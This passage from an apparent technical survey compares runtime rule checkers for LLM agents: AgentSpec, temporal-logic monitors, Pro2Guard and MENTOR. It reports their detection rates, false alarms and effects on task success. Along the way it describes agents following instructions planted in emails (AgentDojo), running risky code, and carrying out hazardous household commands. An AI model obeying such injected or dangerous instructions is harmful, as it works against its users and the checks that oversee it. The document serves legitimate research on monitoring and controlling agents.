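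*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition written as a short piece of code, and an enforcement step. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the language model to reconsider. Unlike the supervisor, AgentSpec has no theorem prover to derive obligations and no procedure for choosing a lesser evil.

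Wang and colleagues compared agents with and without these rules. In a household simulation, the agent received dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. It carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of these instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with the rules. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent when the rules were added.

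In the laptop example, the rule lets the agent find the mug, fill it, pick it up and find the laptop, and stops it only when it is about to pour. The supervisor would act just as late, but this is early enough because an agent holding a full mug can still stop without doing any harm. Many office tasks are similar. If an agent can always pause and ask a person, and no rule forbids the delay, a checker doesn't need to predict anything.

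In another test, researchers prompted an agent to run risky code. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In two of the 25 risk categories, which accounted for 58 attempts, the code did not contain the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged about 91 per cent of attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

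AgentSpec also prevented every violation in eight driving scenarios, though the driving software, Apollo, doesn't use a language model. One rule increased the car's following distance when another vehicle was less than 10 metres ahead. As with the range rules in Pac-Man, the person who wrote the rule had to foresee the danger. The researchers wrote the household and code rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show how well the rules handle known dangers.

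### What a record of past calls can and cannot catch

Suppose an office assistant may read confidential files and may email people outside the company, but must not send them anything confidential. A checker that checks only the type of the current call would let the assistant read a confidential file and then email it to an outsider.

A checker with a record of past calls can apply a stricter rule, under which the agent may not email outsiders once it has read a confidential file:

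$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{emailOutsider} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{P}\,\mathit{readConfidential})$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{P}$ means "at some earlier point". The rule prevents the leak but also blocks harmless emails. AgentSpec can express such a rule because its conditions can use everything the agent has done so far.

Now suppose the assistant must also confirm an appointment with an outside client before it finishes. If it reads a confidential file first, it can no longer send the confirmation without breaking the rule:

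| Proposed call | Check of this call alone | Check with a record | Check that also looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file before confirming | allow | allow | block until the confirmation is sent |
| Confirm after reading the file | allow | block | does not arise |

When the agent issues the call to read the file, the record is complete and contains no violation. To block that call, the checker has to determine that the ban and the duty will conflict later. Reading the file first is like taking the one-way road R at the junction.

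Systems differ in how much of this they can determine. The rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can refer to the results of earlier calls, but not to those of the current call or later ones. *Sapien* (2026) describes a checker that allows a call only if the calls so far plus the new one could begin a permitted sequence. If the confirmation comes before the file is read in every permitted sequence, this checker would block reading the file first. It would do so using the policy, without a model of how the tools behave.

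### How much the record helps in practice

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested rules about past events on recorded runs. Their largest set of runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails and other data is meant to divert an agent from its task. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky type of action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 runs in which the agent had followed the planted instructions, and 29.3 per cent of 123 ordinary runs.

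The AgentDojo recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same results. None of the three benchmarks they examined recorded when events happened, so a rule such as "only with consent from the last 24 hours" couldn't be tested on them.

Using the record reduced false alarms when it contained relevant information. In the banking tasks, a general rule against unapproved payments flagged 44 per cent of the ordinary runs. A narrower rule, which flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier data, flagged 24 per cent of them, but detection of harmful runs fell from 79.2 to 70 per cent. This comparison included only 25 ordinary banking runs. In a larger set of 700 such runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

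The researchers also measured when the alarms came. In 52.4 per cent of the harmful AgentDojo runs, one of the five general rules raised an alarm before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. In 17.7 per cent, the alarm came only at that call, and in the rest there was none. The early alarms occurred because an earlier call had already broken a rule, so they were not predictions. The results come from replaying finished runs, so they don't show what an agent would have done after a blocked call.

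### Predicting violations from earlier runs

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, try to intervene before any rule is broken. Their program describes each situation by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". It then counts how often one situation followed another in recorded runs. If situation $s$ occurred $n_s$ times and $s'$ came next $n_{ss'}$ times, the estimated probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is:

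$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s) = \frac{n_{ss'} + 1}{n_s + k_s}$$

Here $k_s$ is the number of situations that could come next. The added 1 gives a possible step some probability even if no recorded run contained it. For example, if a situation occurred 20 times and has two possible successors, a successor that never followed it still gets a probability of 1/22.

The program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe situation. In the microwave example, this chance was 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork was in the microwave. With a limit of 0.05, Pro2Guard would step in before the agent switched the microwave on.

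When Pro2Guard stopped an agent doing household tasks at an estimated risk above 0.1, it intervened in 93.6 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the agent completed only 17.54 per cent of its tasks. When Pro2Guard used a different threshold and prompted the agent to reconsider instead of stopping it, it intervened in 65.37 per cent of the unsafe tasks, and the agent completed 80.4 per cent of its tasks.

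A revised version, named ProbGuard, used 30 recorded runs for each of seven driving scenarios. It warned before the violation in all seven, but the results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Warn when the estimated chance of staying safe is below | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
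| 0.7 | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

A hundredth of a second is too short to be useful, and a warning that also comes in every safe run doesn't help tell safe runs from unsafe ones. The lowest threshold gave the most useful results, with more than six seconds' warning in four scenarios and less than one second in the other three. An earlier monitor, REDriver, gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios at its loosest setting. At its strictest, it warned between 0.77 and 15.84 seconds ahead. These tests used the Apollo driving software, as the AgentSpec tests did, so the figures provide little evidence about language models.

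The method also assumes that the next situation depends only on the current one. If the description of the office assistant's situation omits whether it has read a confidential file, the estimated risk will be the same either way, so prediction still needs the relevant history. Wang and Sun acknowledge this weakness. They also calculate that even their weaker statistical guarantee would require between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs.

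A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of a violation assuming the agent acts as safely as it can after the current step, whereas Pro2Guard estimates that risk from how the agent usually behaves. A high estimate from Pro2Guard may mean that a violation has become unavoidable, or only that the agent often makes a mistake it could still avoid.

### Checking whether a compliant way to finish remains

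*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the STARs shield to language-model agents. A language model first translates a written manual into temporal logic and rules about tool-call arguments. A program then builds the same kind of game that other shields use, in which the agent's moves are tool calls and the environment's moves are their results. Before each call, MENTOR checks whether the agent could still finish its task without breaking the rules if it made that call. This check could stop the office assistant from reading the file until the confirmation had gone out.

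The game can be small because it includes only results that are relevant to the manual. If a travel policy forbids flights under 500 kilometres, the game needs to include only whether a trip is shorter than that. MENTOR therefore doesn't need a full model of the environment, but it can predict only what the manual describes.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec on four sets of tasks. These are the percentages of runs that succeeded with two open language models, using the version of MENTOR that sends the agent written feedback:

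| Tasks | Qwen3: no check | Qwen3: AgentSpec | Qwen3: MENTOR | Qwen3.6: no check | Qwen3.6: AgentSpec | Qwen3.6: MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 71 | 80 | 72 | 84 | 79 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48 | 54 | 78 | 67 | 66 | 77 |
| Retail | 31 | 47 | 53 | 46 | 51 | 49 |
| Airline | 46 | 51 | 75 | 63 | 60 | 67 |

MENTOR clearly helped the smaller model, Qwen3. For Qwen3.6, the average was 62 per cent without a check, 65 with AgentSpec and 68 with MENTOR. AgentSpec had the highest figure on two of the four sets. Most individual figures have a standard error of five to seven points, so small differences may be due to chance.

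The experiments also don't show how much of the improvement comes from foresight. When MENTOR blocks a call, it suggests one that would be allowed, and it normally doesn't let the agent finish while a duty is open. AgentSpec, as set up in the experiments, did not suggest alternatives. In one task, the user wanted a business-class flight that the manual didn't permit. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, but in five runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR suggested the same flight in economy class. This solved the problem without prediction, because the agent only needed to know what it was allowed to do. The ablation studies varied the language models inside MENTOR but didn't separate the effect of its suggestions from that of its look-ahead.

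### What is harder than in a game

Pac-Man's program gave the supervisor the exact position of every ghost. An office agent often receives facts as free text, so MENTOR uses another language model to label them. In the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80 per cent of the tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. It did so on only 2 to 7 per cent with five open models that weren't specially trained to label. In the retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference.

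Translating the rules can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues had a language model write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87.26 per cent of the risky code in their tests and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules protected only the files named in the model's examples. Another rule banned all pouring, so the household agent couldn't water a plant. MENTOR's translation process compares the formal rules with test cases and revises the rules. But the test cases also come from a language model, and Anand and colleagues stress that agreement between the rules and the test cases doesn't prove the translation correct.

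Even a perfect translation wouldn't specify how the world will respond to a call. Suppose the client's confirmation needs a manager's approval, and the manager leaves at noon. At 11:30, the assistant starts a report that takes an hour. The manual doesn't include the manager's hours, so a checker that relies on it would allow this. By the time the assistant asks for approval, the manager has left.
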